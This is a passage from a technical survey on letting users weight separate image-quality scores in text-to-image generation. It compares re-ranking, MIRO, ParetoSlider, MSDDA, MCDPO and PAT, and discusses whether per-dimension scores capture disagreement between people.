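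PG-OT's images had a higher CLIP score than the original generator's in only 43.6% of cases. CLIP scores predict human preference poorly, so this may not mean that the images were less faithful. But PG-OT had stopped using CLIP as a reward by the end of training, and its success came partly from relying on fewer scores.

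## Letting users set the weights

A program can use a user's weights to rank finished images or to guide the generator as it makes them. Ranking works with any generator and any scorers, while guiding generation usually requires a generator trained to accept the weights, or several generators that each favour one quality.

### Re-ranking finished images

Re-ranking is best-of-n selection that uses the user's own weighted sum instead of a pooled score. Reward models score all n images on every dimension. A program then standardises the scores, applies the user's weights and shows the images in order of their weighted sums.

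The scores stay the same when the user changes a weight, so the program can reorder the images immediately. A developer can also add a dimension without retraining the generator. If no weights would select the image the user wants, the developer can replace the weighted sum with a threshold.

The main drawback of re-ranking is the computation needed to generate and score so many images. In *MIRO*, Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues (2026) tested it with a small generator and up to 128 images per prompt. Generating one image took about 4 trillion arithmetic operations and generating 128 took 532 trillion, not counting the scoring.

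Re-ranking also can't show the user anything the generator didn't make. If one image in 20 is both attractive and faithful to the prompt, a batch of 8 has a 34% chance of containing at least one such image, while a batch of 128 almost certainly contains one.

### The trade-off curve

Suppose a generator makes 8 images per prompt, and their aesthetics and faithfulness scores are uncorrelated and follow bell curves. The table shows how many standard deviations above the mean the top-ranked image scores, averaged over many prompts.

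| Weight on aesthetics | Aesthetics | Prompt faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.42 | 0 |
| 70% | 1.31 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 30% | 0.56 | 1.31 |
| 0% | 0 | 1.42 |

On a chart with aesthetics on one axis and faithfulness on the other, these points lie on a quarter circle, which is a trade-off curve, or Pareto front. No point on it is better than another on both qualities, so choosing between them is a matter of taste. A method that gains 0.8 on both qualities falls inside the curve, and there is no reason to prefer it because the 50% setting is better on both.

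The slope shows how much of one quality is lost to gain more of the other. Lowering the weight on aesthetics from 100% to 70% reduces aesthetics by only 0.11 and raises faithfulness by 0.56, so even someone who cares mostly about aesthetics may want to give faithfulness some weight. Near the other end, a similarly small loss of faithfulness brings a large gain in aesthetics.

Changing the weights selects a different point on the curve, while a better generator or a larger batch moves the whole curve outwards. Increasing the batch from 8 to 128 images raises the highest possible gain on one quality from 1.42 to about 2.6. That is less than twice the gain for 16 times as many images, which is a good reason to try steering the generator instead.

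### MIRO's target for each score

Dufour and colleagues scored 16 million captioned images with seven models: Aesthetic Score, HPS v2, ImageReward, PickScore, VQAScore, a version of CLIP, and SciScore, which measures scientific accuracy. They sorted each model's scores into bins with equal numbers of images. They then trained an image generator, MIRO, from scratch on these images, giving it each image's seven bin numbers along with its caption. MIRO therefore learned what low-scoring and high-scoring images look like on each measure.

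To make a new image, the user sets a target between 0 and 1 for each score. The generator also receives a second list of targets to avoid, which are all 0 by default. At every step it makes one prediction for each list and combines them:

prediction = (1 + ω) × prediction for wanted targets − ω × prediction for unwanted targets

If the two predictions for some part of the image are 0.6 and 0.4, and ω is 2, the result is 1.0. The formula exaggerates the differences between high-scoring and low-scoring images. To strengthen only one quality, the user can make the two lists identical except for that quality.

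The table compares steering with re-ranking. GenEval tests whether images show the right objects, numbers, colours and positions. The other two columns are average scores on a separate set of prompts.

| Method | Images per prompt | GenEval | Aesthetic Score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same generator without score inputs | 1 | 57 | 4.96 | 0.52 |
| MIRO, all targets at 1 | 1 | 68 | 6.28 | 1.11 |
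| MIRO, aesthetic target at 0.625 | 1 | 75 | 5.24 | 1.18 |
| MIRO, best of 128 by Aesthetic Score | 128 | 63 | 6.81 | 1.04 |
| MIRO, best of 128 by ImageReward | 128 | 75 | 6.28 | 1.61 |

Lowering the aesthetic target to 0.625 raised the GenEval score by 7 points but erased about four-fifths of MIRO's gain in Aesthetic Score over the ordinary generator. Re-ranking 128 images by ImageReward and keeping the best one reached the same GenEval score without lowering the Aesthetic Score, but it required generating 128 times as many images.

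The value of 0.625 that Dufour and colleagues call a weight is a target for how attractive the image should be. Because the bins are equally full, it corresponds to an image more attractive than about 62% of the training images. Unlike a weight in a weighted sum, it doesn't set how much beauty can be given up to get the number of objects right. Dufour and colleagues picked 0.625 because it gave the highest GenEval score, so the improvement might be slightly smaller on a new test.

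The seven targets also overlap in what they control. HPS v2, ImageReward and PickScore are pooled scores that partly reward beauty, so a user who lowers only the aesthetic target is still asking for attractive images through the other three. Adding an eighth score would mean scoring the training images again and at least retraining the generator.

### ParetoSlider's weight vector

*ParetoSlider* (Golan, Finkelson and colleagues, 2026) adapts an existing generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5, to accept reward weights that add up to 1. For each training prompt, the researchers drew random weights and gave them to the generator as an input while it made a group of images. Sometimes they put all the weight on one reward so that the generator would also learn the ends of the slider.

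They then standardised each reward within the group and calculated a separate training loss for each:

loss = w_1 × loss for reward 1 + w_2 × loss for reward 2 + …

During training, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 make the first reward count four times as much as the second. The generator receives the weights as input, so it can learn a different behaviour for each setting. After training, the user sets the weights with a slider, and the generator makes an image in the usual way, without calling any reward model.

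Golan and colleagues got smooth transitions when they used the weights to adjust the generator's internal layers, but when they added the weights to the prompt as extra tokens, the images drifted towards one of the two rewards. MIRO uses extra tokens successfully, perhaps because it learned them from the start of training.

The main experiment traded photographic realism against resemblance to a sketch, a choice of style rather than quality. Golan and colleagues measured the results by hypervolume, the area a method's points cover on a trade-off chart after rescaling both scores from 0 to 1. A point at (0.8, 0.5) covers a rectangle of area 0.40. Adding a point at (0.5, 0.8) brings the total to 0.55.

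ParetoSlider's hypervolume was 0.870, compared with 0.435 for five generators trained separately, each with its own fixed weights. The size of this gap is suspicious, because a generator trained for a single setting should do at least as well at that setting as one that has to cover them all. Golan and colleagues found that the separate generators tended to collapse towards whichever reward was dominant, so the gap may mostly be due to this baseline training badly.

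A much simpler method came close to ParetoSlider. Golan and colleagues had a language model rewrite each prompt to ask for a photograph, a sketch or a blend of the two, which gave a hypervolume of 0.827. ParetoSlider had an advantage because it used five settings and the rewritten prompts used three. An extra setting can increase the hypervolume but never reduce it. So when a choice is easy to put into words, a slider may add little except finer steps.

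The results were similar for image editing, where the slider trades following the instruction against preserving the rest of the picture. ParetoSlider's hypervolume was 0.574, compared with 0.516 for five separately trained models and 0.561 for changing how strongly the editor follows the text, a setting many editors already have.

Automatic scorers produced all these figures, which are averages over 100 prompts. Golan and colleagues used different scorers for testing than for training, which makes reward hacking a less likely explanation. They warn that one poor reward model can distort the whole curve. For example, if a sketch scorer merely responds to grey images, moving the slider towards "sketch" will drain the colour from a photograph.

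### MSDDA's mixture of generators

A developer may already have one generator tuned for aesthetics and another for faithfulness. MSDDA, a method from *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and Zou, 2026), combines such generators without further training.

At each denoising step, generator i describes the next, slightly cleaner image with a bell curve that has mean μ_i and variance σ_i². MSDDA merges the curves using the user's weights w_i:

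1/σ² = Σ w_i / σ_i²

μ = σ² Σ (w_i / σ_i²) μ_i

It draws the next image from the merged curve, gives that image to every generator, and repeats. If the variances are equal, μ is the weighted average of the means. Otherwise, the generator with the smaller variance gets more influence than the user asked for.

This happened in the paper's own experiment, where the researchers tuned one copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageReward, which they used to measure faithfulness, and another on the aesthetics scorer VILA. They set the noise level to 0.8 for the first and 1.0 for the second. In the usual sampler, the variance is proportional to the square of this setting, so equal weights would give the ImageReward copy about 61% of the influence.

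The researchers compared MSDDA with Reward Soup, which averages the two generators' parameters into a single generator. Higher scores are better, and the original Stable Diffusion scored 0.22 on ImageReward and −0.15 on VILA.

| Weight on ImageReward | MSDDA, ImageReward | MSDDA, VILA | Reward Soup, ImageReward | Reward Soup, VILA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
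| 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.65 | −0.12 |

MSDDA dominates Reward Soup at all three settings. Raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.5 adds 0.21 to MSDDA's ImageReward score and lowers its VILA score by 0.26. Going on to 0.8 lowers VILA by another 0.24 but adds only 0.04 to ImageReward, so users have little reason to go past 0.5.

MSDDA is slower than Reward Soup because it runs every generator at every step. It took 10.14 seconds per image with two generators, while Reward Soup took 5.08. With four qualities, and so four generators, it would take roughly 20 seconds. Two methods that use the reward models during generation were much slower, at 122 and 185 seconds.

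Zhang and colleagues prove that MSDDA introduces no approximation error, but the proof applies only to generators tuned with a particular step-by-step objective. They tuned the generators in their experiment with an older method, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover these results. MSDDA's sampling procedure is the same as that of an earlier method, DeRaDiff.

The test was also narrow. It used 25 prompts, such as "A blue colored apple", and scored the images with the same two models whose scores the generators had been trained to raise. It is unknown whether the mixture works as well for complicated scenes, or whether its images look better to people.

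### MCDPO's wins and ties

MCDPO gives users coarser control. Its training teaches a generator which qualities each image won or lost on. The user then marks each dimension as "win" or "tie", and the generator steers towards the winning condition and away from the losing one, much as MIRO steers between two lists of targets.

*Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* gives results for several combinations. The table shows how often the images scored higher than those from the original Stable Diffusion 1.5, so 50% means no improvement.

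| Dimensions set to "win" | Aesthetics | CLIP | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics only | 95.8 | 49.3 | 73.1 |
| CLIP only | 76.5 | 59.0 | 75.0 |
| All five | 91.8 | 57.6 | 82.9 |
| All five, with aesthetics on only for the last 25 of 50 steps | 90.6 | 59.6 | 81.0 |

Targeting aesthetics alone raises the aesthetic win rate by 4 points but eliminates the improvement in faithfulness as measured by CLIP. That would be a bad tradeoff for most users.

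The last row, where aesthetics is switched on halfway through, is more useful. Early steps mostly determine what is in the picture and where, while later steps determine its finer appearance, so the generator can arrange the scene before aesthetics starts to influence the image. This gives the highest CLIP win rate in the table and lowers the aesthetics result by only about 1 point.

The controls are far from independent. With only CLIP set to "win", the images still beat the original generator's on aesthetics 76.5% of the time, because MCDPO's training improved the generator in general. Depending on the user's settings, the aesthetic win rate ranges from roughly 76% to 96%, and the CLIP win rate from 49% to 60%. A user could in principle also give the dimensions unequal strengths, but the experiments only switch them on and off.

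### Choosing weights with sliders

Most of these methods leave the user to pick the numbers. This is difficult because a setting of 0.7 means something different in each system, and none of these meanings corresponds directly to how much a person cares about beauty. In MIRO it is a level of quality, in ParetoSlider it is a share of the training loss, and in MSDDA it is a share of the influence on each step, which the variances then alter.

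A user can still learn what a slider does by moving it and looking at the results. Re-ranking suits this well because the images change order immediately. With a steered generator, the user has to wait for a new image at each setting, and if the random starting noise also changes, it will be hard to tell which differences the slider caused.

### Inferring weights from past choices

Alternatively, a system can work out the weights from pictures the user has already chosen. *Personalize at Test Time* does this with a method called PAT, which starts with a list of 512 visual attributes, including art styles, colour palettes and moods. A vision-language model marked which attributes were present in each of 50,000 images, and a neural network compressed the marks into 50 dimensions. A scorer then learned to rate any image on all 50.

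PAT then fits separate weights to each user's recorded choices, using the same kind of regression as VisionReward. Fifty weights are a lot to estimate from a dozen choices, so PAT splits each weight into a part that everyone shares and a personal adjustment. A penalty on large adjustments keeps users with few recorded choices close to the average.

The researchers tested PAT on the recorded choices of 631 Pick-a-Pic users. They held back 50 pairs per user and fitted the weights to the rest, which was 11 to 20 pairs for some users and more than 60 for most. PAT predicted about 77% of the held-back choices. Using one set of weights for everyone was 5.5 to 7.9 percentage points less accurate, depending on how many choices the users had made.

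That is good evidence that people differ in stable ways that weights can capture. The accuracy may be somewhat inflated, though. The researchers describe dividing each user's data by pair, not by prompt, so a held-back pair could share a prompt, or even an image, with a pair used for fitting. The 631 were also the users with the most recorded choices. Sharing information between users helped by about 1 point for those with 21 to 30 training pairs but made no difference for those with the fewest, who should have needed it most.

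PAT's 50 dimensions are mixtures of attributes, without names like "aesthetics" or "detail". The fitted weights can predict what someone will like, but they would make poor sliders because the user couldn't tell what each one did.

A separate experiment used five simulated users, each with weights that the researchers had assigned to five familiar scores. Each simulated user always chose the image with the higher weighted total. After 100 choices, the fitted weights predicted about 90% of new choices, compared with about 80% for the best single score. The fitted weights themselves were less accurate, as this example shows.

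| Score | True weight | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Aesthetic Score | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Colourfulness | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| HPS v2 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| PickScore | 0.22 | 0.44 |

The fit doubled the weight on PickScore and dropped aesthetics, yet it predicted nearly 89% of this user's choices. The scores overlap, so PickScore can probably substitute for some of the others. A system using this fit would make mostly right recommendations, but it would be wrong to tell the user "you don't care about aesthetics". Real people are also less consistent than these simulated users, and their choices may not follow a weighted sum.

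### From predicted choices to new images

To make an image for a particular user, PAT adjusts the random noise the generator starts from and leaves the generator unchanged. It generates an image, calculates how small changes in the noise would affect the user's predicted score, changes the noise to raise that score, and repeats this 30 times. A simpler method could use the same predicted scores to re-rank an ordinary batch of images.

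PAT's images beat those from plain Stable Diffusion 3.5 in 63.0% of comparisons. An earlier method, PPD, won 58.5%, and adding a written description of the user's taste to the prompt won 55.7%. PPD uses a vision-language model to process four of the user's past choices, then feeds the result to a generator fine-tuned to accept it. General scores for quality and faithfulness hardly changed, which suggests that PAT was matching the profiles and not just making better pictures.

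But the 631 users never saw these images. GPT-5.5 wrote a profile of each user's taste from ten of their past choices, then judged which new image fitted the profile better. The 63.0% depends on how well GPT-5.5's judgments matched each user's taste, and nobody checked them against the users' own.

Real users have tested only PAT's predictions about existing images. The evidence that MIRO, ParetoSlider and MSDDA respond to a user's settings comes entirely from automatic scorers. People ranked MCDPO's images against other generators' images, but they had no control over the settings. Nobody in these projects set the weights, looked at the resulting images and reported whether they were closer to what they wanted.

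## Do separate scores capture disagreement between people?

They do if people agree about the scores and differ only in how much they care about each one. The value that person u places on image x is then

U_u(x) = w_u · s(x)

Here s(x) is the list of the image's scores and w_u is the person's list of weights. The dot means multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results. Only the weights depend on the person. Any system that lets users set weights, or infers them from past choices, relies on this assumption.

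If the assumption holds and nobody gives any quality a negative weight, everyone should prefer image A to image B when A scores at least as high on every quality and higher on at least one. People should disagree only when each image scores higher on at least one quality. MHP's raters gave the labels needed to test this, but Zhang and colleagues averaged them.

### Several explanations for a 55/45 split

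In the 60/40 example, image A scores 8 for aesthetics and 4 for prompt faithfulness, and image B scores 5 and 8. Now suppose 55 raters weight aesthetics at 0.7 and faithfulness at 0.3, and always choose A. The other 45 have the reverse weights and always choose B.

Now suppose that 100 raters each lean slightly towards A and would choose it 55% of the time. Or suppose that 10 raters definitely prefer A, while 90 have no preference and pick at random. The expected vote is 55 to 45 in all three cases. A pooled score trained on these votes would put A ahead by ln(55/45), about 0.20.

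*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) argues that when anonymous raters have to pick one of two options, their answers don't contain enough information to tell whether a split comes from stable differences between people or from people who had no real preference. A better model can't solve this problem using the same answers.

Asking the same people again can help, because raters with fixed weights give the same answer twice. Someone who chooses A 55% of the time repeats their answer 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5% of the time. In the group with 90 undecided raters, 55% of answers are repeated, so telling that group from the unsure one would take more than two answers from each rater. Researchers also have to know which answers came from the same person, so this doesn't work with anonymous votes.

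Showing people the same pair repeatedly still doesn't explain why 45 people always choose B. They may care more about faithfulness, or they may find B more beautiful. To find out, researchers need the same people's choices on other pairs, including some that differ only in beauty. If everyone scores the images the same way, they will agree on the pairs that differ only in beauty.

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) proves that no fixed number of repeated comparisons is always enough to tell which of two images a population prefers on average, because two populations can give the same data while their average preferences favour opposite images. The difficulty comes from people with very strong preferences.

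When each person answers once, different populations can produce the same 55/45 vote for image A over image B. Everyone might choose A 55% of the time, or nine people in ten might choose A 61% of the time while the tenth chooses it once in 10,000 tries. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the average preference is 0.20 in favour of A in the first population and 0.51 in favour of B in the second. A second answer from each person would distinguish these two populations, but other pairs of populations would still be indistinguishable.

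### How a pooled score settles the split

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's answer but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the criterion they had in mind, or a momentary lapse. The paper proves that a pooled Bradley–Terry score ranks items by their Borda count, the average probability that a rater prefers an item to the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn at random, and a model flexible enough to give any item any score.

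If we add an image C that scores 4 for aesthetics and 7 for faithfulness, B dominates it. The 55 raters who favour beauty then rank the images A, B, C, and the other 45 rank them B, C, A.

| Image | Share preferring it to A | To B | To C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

B now has the highest pooled score, although 55 of the 100 raters still prefer A to B. No one's taste has changed, and B gained only because people also compared it with a worse image. Ranking B first may be a sensible compromise, since it is nobody's last choice, but no one chose that compromise deliberately. With personal weights, each person's order of A and B depends only on those two images.

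The argument for pooling is mainly practical. Pooling needs fewer labels, and a developer who knows nothing about a user has to rely on some average anyway. Separate scores have also done little to improve predictions of overall choices. In MPS, the mask that produces the separate scores raised accuracy on overall preference by only 0.13 points.

Pooling does more damage when criteria conflict sharply. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained scorers on comparisons of chatbot answers. Raters had judged half of the comparisons on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. A scorer trained only on the helpfulness labels picked the more helpful answer 72.6% of the time, compared with 68.2% for one trained on both sets. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, the scorer trained only on harmlessness gave the harmful answer a higher score for 3.7% of prompts, compared with 25.1%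 for the pooled scorer.

This is strong evidence for scoring criteria separately, but it comes from ratings of text. The researchers who collected the labels also told raters which criterion to use, whereas someone choosing between two pictures usually mixes several criteria without noticing.

### Predicting the spread of opinion

One alternative is to keep overall labels and predict a range of scores for each item. Siththaranjan and colleagues do this with distributional preference learning. One version gives each item a bell curve with its own mean and variance, and another assigns probabilities to a fixed set of score levels. They then calculate how much of the total variation comes from differences between items:

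r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within items)

A low r² suggests that hidden context affects many answers. The version of the method with bell curves gave an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for both together, so it detected the conflict without knowing which criterion a rater had used. But no particular value of r² signals a conflict, because the version with fixed levels gave 0.53 for the harmlessness labels alone.

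A wide distribution also doesn't show what people disagree about. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) illustrates this with an artificial problem in which four types of rater have different favourites. A pooled score averages the four types' preferences. Distributional preference learning shows that the scores are uncertain but doesn't separate the types. The paper's own model separates them by first inferring a hidden description of each rater from that rater's choices.

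A spread is still useful for deciding when to be careful. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), also about language models, trains a model to predict a mean and a variance, using every annotator's label instead of only the majority's. Developers can then remove the answers people are likely to disagree about, or handle them separately, without paying for several labels on every new pair. Z-Reward's distributions are a weaker basis for this because they are learned mostly from one rating per image.

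A soft label, such as 55% for one image and 45% for the other, may contain no information about disagreement between people. *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents its method, SmPO, as a way to represent varied human preferences when training an image generator, but its soft labels come from PickScore. SmPO rescales the PickScore scores so that the highest and lowest in the dataset are one point apart, then converts the gap between two images' scores into a probability that people prefer the higher-scoring image.

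SmPO changes the DPO loss by multiplying the difference between the two images by 10(2p − 1). A pair with p = 0.5 therefore has no effect on training. A pair with p = 0.55 counts as it would under ordinary DPO, and the most unequal pair possible, with p = 0.73, counts 4.6 times as much. This is a reasonable way to reduce the influence of nearly equal pairs. But p depends only on PickScore's scores for the two images, so SmPO can't distinguish a pair that raters firmly disagree about from a pair that they are all unsure about.

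Lu and colleagues tested the soft labels separately from their other change, a better estimate of the noisy images used in training. Adding the soft labels raised the HPS v2.1 score from 29.01 to 29.31 and the ImageReward score from 0.778 to 0.885. Across five automatic measures, the labels account for 7% to 29% of the total improvement over ordinary DPO. Some of that gain may come from replacing the recorded human winners with the winners PickScore picks, which happens in the same step.

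### Learning each person's taste

To model individuals, researchers can learn the dimensions from people's choices instead of naming them in advance. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) trains a large shared network that turns each item into a list of features, and gives each person a short list of weights on those features. The formula has the same form as U_u(x) = w_u · s(x). Raters only compare items, so they don't need to be able to put their criteria into words.

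The disadvantage is that choices alone don't determine what the features mean. Suppose a person's value for an image is w_1 a + w_2 f, where a is aesthetics and f is faithfulness. The same value equals

(w_1 + w_2)/2 × (a + f) + (w_1 − w_2)/2 × (a − f)

A model could therefore learn "generally good" and "more beautiful than faithful" as its two features and predict exactly the same choices. The best argument for collecting separate labels is that they avoid this by tying each score to a quality people can recognise. A developer can then tell a user that two images differ in beauty and faithfulness, rather than in two unnamed features.

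*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) uses types of people as the shared part. Its model learns a small number of typical tastes and describes each person as a mixture of them, for example 70% of one and 30% of another. In the version used for images, the model gives an image a separate score for each typical taste, given the prompt, and adds these scores using the person's mixture as weights. This is again a dot product, but the separate scores measure how well the image suits each type of person, not how much of a certain quality it has.

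To test whether PAL could find groups with different tastes, Chen and colleagues put colour filters on Pick-a-Pic images and created two groups of artificial users who preferred different colours. PAL predicted 95.2% of these users' choices, compared with 75.4% for a model that assumed everyone had the same taste. In another simulation, increasing the number of typical tastes in the model made predictions worse when each person had given only a few answers.

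With real choices, adding more tastes has helped much less. On Pick-a-Pic pairs that don't overlap with PickScore's training data, PAL reached 70.0% and PickScore 68.0%. But Chen and colleagues report that PAL can beat existing scorers even with one taste for everybody, so the improvement doesn't come from modelling differences between people. On comparisons of text summaries, accuracy was 59.3% with one taste, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten.

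Chen and colleagues suggest that Pick-a-Pic contains little disagreement. Users disagreed on only 701 (5.6%) of the 12,487 pairs that more than one user judged. Chen and colleagues attribute this to strict written criteria, but that explanation fits ImageReward better, because Pick-a-Pic users just picked the image they liked. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the test by Kirstain and colleagues, in which human experts correctly guessed the users' choices only 68% of the time. The pairs that more than one user judged are probably not typical.

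In PAT's results on the same dataset, by contrast, personal weights clearly improved predictions. Both findings can be right, because *Personalize at Test Time* tested only the users with the most recorded choices. A model can't learn much about a person's taste from five judged pairs, however unusual that taste is.

Studies in which several people judge the same image provide stronger evidence for individual differences. Maerten and colleagues tested their personal model of aesthetic ratings on people who had not contributed to its training. It predicted individual ratings better than every pooled scorer they tried, including HPSv3. It also predicted average ratings better, although pooled scorers should be good at that, so part of its advantage probably comes from training on the same kind of images and ratings rather than from using information about the person.

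*Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) uses a vision-language model to infer each person's criteria from their past choices, then compare new pairs of images on those criteria. It doesn't assume that people share any dimensions, so it can account for a quality that someone cares about but no standard list includes. However, the inferred criteria may be wrong, and two users' scores no longer measure the same things.

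### How far people agree on each dimension

If people really share the scores, several raters should give an image similar ratings on each dimension. Researchers often measure this with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

The observed disagreement is the average distance between two people's ratings of the same image. The chance disagreement is the average distance between two ratings drawn from the whole dataset. How distance is measured depends on the kind of scale. If the observed disagreement is 0.5 and the chance disagreement is 1.5, alpha is 1 − 0.5/1.5, or 0.67.

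Wu and colleagues conclude that visual quality is inherently more subjective than instruction following, based on EditReward's alphas of 0.60 and 0.67 respectively. The difference is fairly small, however, and varies from 0.10 in one of their two sets of images to 0.05 in the other. Visual quality also combines plausibility, artefacts and aesthetics, so two experts could agree on all three and still give different ratings because they weigh them differently. Merging several qualities into one score hides that kind of disagreement.

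Alpha also depends heavily on how researchers ask the question. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) had online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk rate 100 generated images and 100 real ones. One version of the task used general labels for the five points on each scale. The other described each point more precisely and asked whether the picture looked real or AI-generated, instead of asking about its general quality.

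The table shows alpha for these two versions, for the precise version with different groups of workers, and for a larger study that followed.

| Setting | Prompt faithfulness | Quality or realism |
|---|---|---|
| General wording | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Precise wording | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Precise wording, workers from any country | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Precise wording, workers with the platform's top status | 0.44 | 0.53 |
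| Larger study, everyday captions | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Larger study, difficult prompts | 0.19 | 0.13 |

Precise wording more than doubled alpha on both dimensions, and a better choice of workers raised it further. People agreed more about realism than faithfulness in the trials, but less in the larger study. A single alpha is therefore not a measure of how subjective a quality is.

Otani and colleagues attribute the low agreement on difficult prompts to long texts and rare words, which are harder to judge. Another, simpler cause may be that the everyday captions included real photographs, which workers rated much higher than most generated images, while the difficult prompts had only generated ones. When images are closer in quality, the disagreement expected by chance falls, so alpha falls even if people judge as well as before.

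Some disagreement disappears when people talk to each other. *EditScore* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) built a test set of edited images by having two experts discuss each set of edits until they agreed on a ranking. This raised the rate of full agreement on whether an edit had left the rest of the picture alone by 12.12% compared with independent judgements. An expert who misses a change in the background can correct the mistake once the other points it out. But the joint ranking also removes differences of taste that remained after the discussion, so it would be useless for fitting personal weights.

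The assumption that people would give the same scores is therefore roughly right for qualities they can check, if the question is precise. It is weakest for aesthetics, where the designers in TASTE and the raters recruited by Maerten and colleagues often disagreed even when judging a single criterion.

### Who decides which end of a scale is good

People could agree on how blurred or gloomy an image is and still want different amounts of either. A dimension score usually has one of these preferences built in. For example, VisionReward's annotation guide puts very clear images at the top of the clarity scale and completely blurry ones at the bottom.

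Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, turned such descriptions into image prompts. For each of 300 captions of everyday photographs, they randomly picked two to four dimensions from a set of 12 used in VisionReward, including lighting, colour, detail and emotion. A language model then rewrote the caption to ask for what the guide describes as bad on those dimensions. Ten image generators each made one image from the original caption and one from the rewritten one.

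A vision-language model judged which of the two images fitted the new prompt better, and its judgements agreed well with people's. Guo and colleagues then gave several scorers the new prompt and both images. The table shows how often each picked the better-fitting image. The last column, AUROC, measures whether a scorer favours the deliberately flawed image more when that image is the right answer. It is 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect scorer.

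| Scorer | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 38.1% | 0.385 |
| HPS v2.1 | 56.5% | 0.534 |
| MPS | 70.6% | 0.580 |
| ImageReward | 76.2% | 0.709 |
| PickScore | 85.1% | 0.713 |
| CLIP | 91.3% | 0.810 |
| BLIP | 96.5% | 0.888 |

Accuracy overstates how well most of the scorers perform. Other statistics in the same results imply that the flawed image was the correct answer in at least 90% of pairs, so a program that always picked it would be more accurate than every preference-trained scorer. MPS's AUROC is only slightly better than chance.

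BLIP and CLIP, which match images with text and have no preference training, did best, so the prompts were not too hard to interpret. HPSv3 scored the conventionally attractive image higher in most cases, even though the prompt described something else.

Guo and colleagues found the same bias in two narrower tests. They edited happy scenes to show anger, fear or sadness while trying to keep everything else the same. When the prompt asked for the negative emotion, HPSv3 scored the matching image higher in 19% of cases for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. They also collected 2,928 photographs whose blur, grain or odd exposure looked intentional. Although the prompt described the photograph's style, HPSv3 scored clean generated images of the same subjects an average of 5.9 points higher, on a scale of about 0 to 15.

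These scores reflect the taste of particular people. VisionReward's designers wrote the guide. HPSv3 accepted only annotators who agreed with professional artists at least 80% of the time, and nearly 89% of its annotators were between 18 and 40. Majority taste is a sensible default for users who ask for nothing special, but the users in this experiment made special requests.

The results support scoring faithfulness separately. CLIP's 91.3% suggests that when a request is in the prompt, someone who can put all the weight on faithfulness gets the right image without a new aesthetics score. But adding a faithfulness reward may not be enough. DanceFlux, a generator trained on both HPS v2.1 and CLIP, made an image that fitted the new prompt better than its ordinary image in only about 36% of cases.

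### Negative weights

A user who likes dark or grainy pictures may not mention it in every prompt. In principle, such a user could give lighting or clarity a negative weight, so that a lower score on that quality raises an image's overall score.

Guo and colleagues' data offer a partial test. They trained a vision-language model on VisionReward's labels to score each dimension separately. For all ten generators, the deliberately flawed images had lower total scores on the requested dimensions. The average drop ranged from 0.67 for DanceFlux to 3.26 for Google's Nano Banana. On average, reversing the signs of the weights would therefore favour the flawed images that were requested. The test is close to a best case because the prompts and the training labels came from the same guide. Guo and colleagues don't report how many individual pairs the reversed scores would rank correctly.

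Neither a positive nor a negative weight works when someone wants a moderate amount of a quality. Suppose three equally faithful images score 5, 3 and 1 for clarity. Any positive weight selects the sharpest image and any negative weight selects the blurriest, but a person who likes a little grain would want the middle one. A rule based on distance from a target, such as −(clarity − 3)², can select it. One version of PAL uses this kind of rule, scoring an image by its distance from a person's ideal point.

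VisionReward's checklist could also handle this case, because it splits clarity into four steps. With weights of +1 on the two lower steps and −1 on the two higher ones, the five levels from completely blurry to very clear get totals of 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0, so the ordinary image scores highest. But Xu and colleagues' fitting procedure sets every negative weight to zero, so it would never learn this preference from a person's choices.

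Negative weights also need narrow dimensions, because a negative weight on MHP's broad aesthetics score would favour images with bad light, colour and composition all at once.

PAT's formula allows negative weights, and its 50 dimensions are fairly narrow. However, *Personalize at Test Time* trains each dimension to give a higher score to the image people chose, as well as to respond to that dimension's own visual attributes. Each dimension therefore reflects average taste, which the personal weights have to undo for anyone who disagrees.

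### The missing comparison

The most informative experiment would fit three kinds of model to the same people's choices and test them on held-out choices. A pooled model would give each image the same score for everyone. A second model would combine named scores, such as aesthetics and faithfulness, using different weights for each person. An individual model could learn any pattern in a person's choices, including their own idea of beauty.

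If personal weights predicted choices better than the pooled score, and the individual models did no better than personal weights, most stable disagreement would be about how much each quality matters. If the individual models clearly did better, people would differ in how they judge the qualities, or would care about something missing from the list.

The experiment in *Personalize at Test Time* comes closest to answering this question. The table shows the accuracy on unseen choices with 50 dimensions, before adding the step that shares information between users.

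| Shared scores | Same weights for everyone | Personal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed before fitting the weights | 65.9% | 74.0% |
| Trained further on the users' choices | 69.5% | 76.7% |

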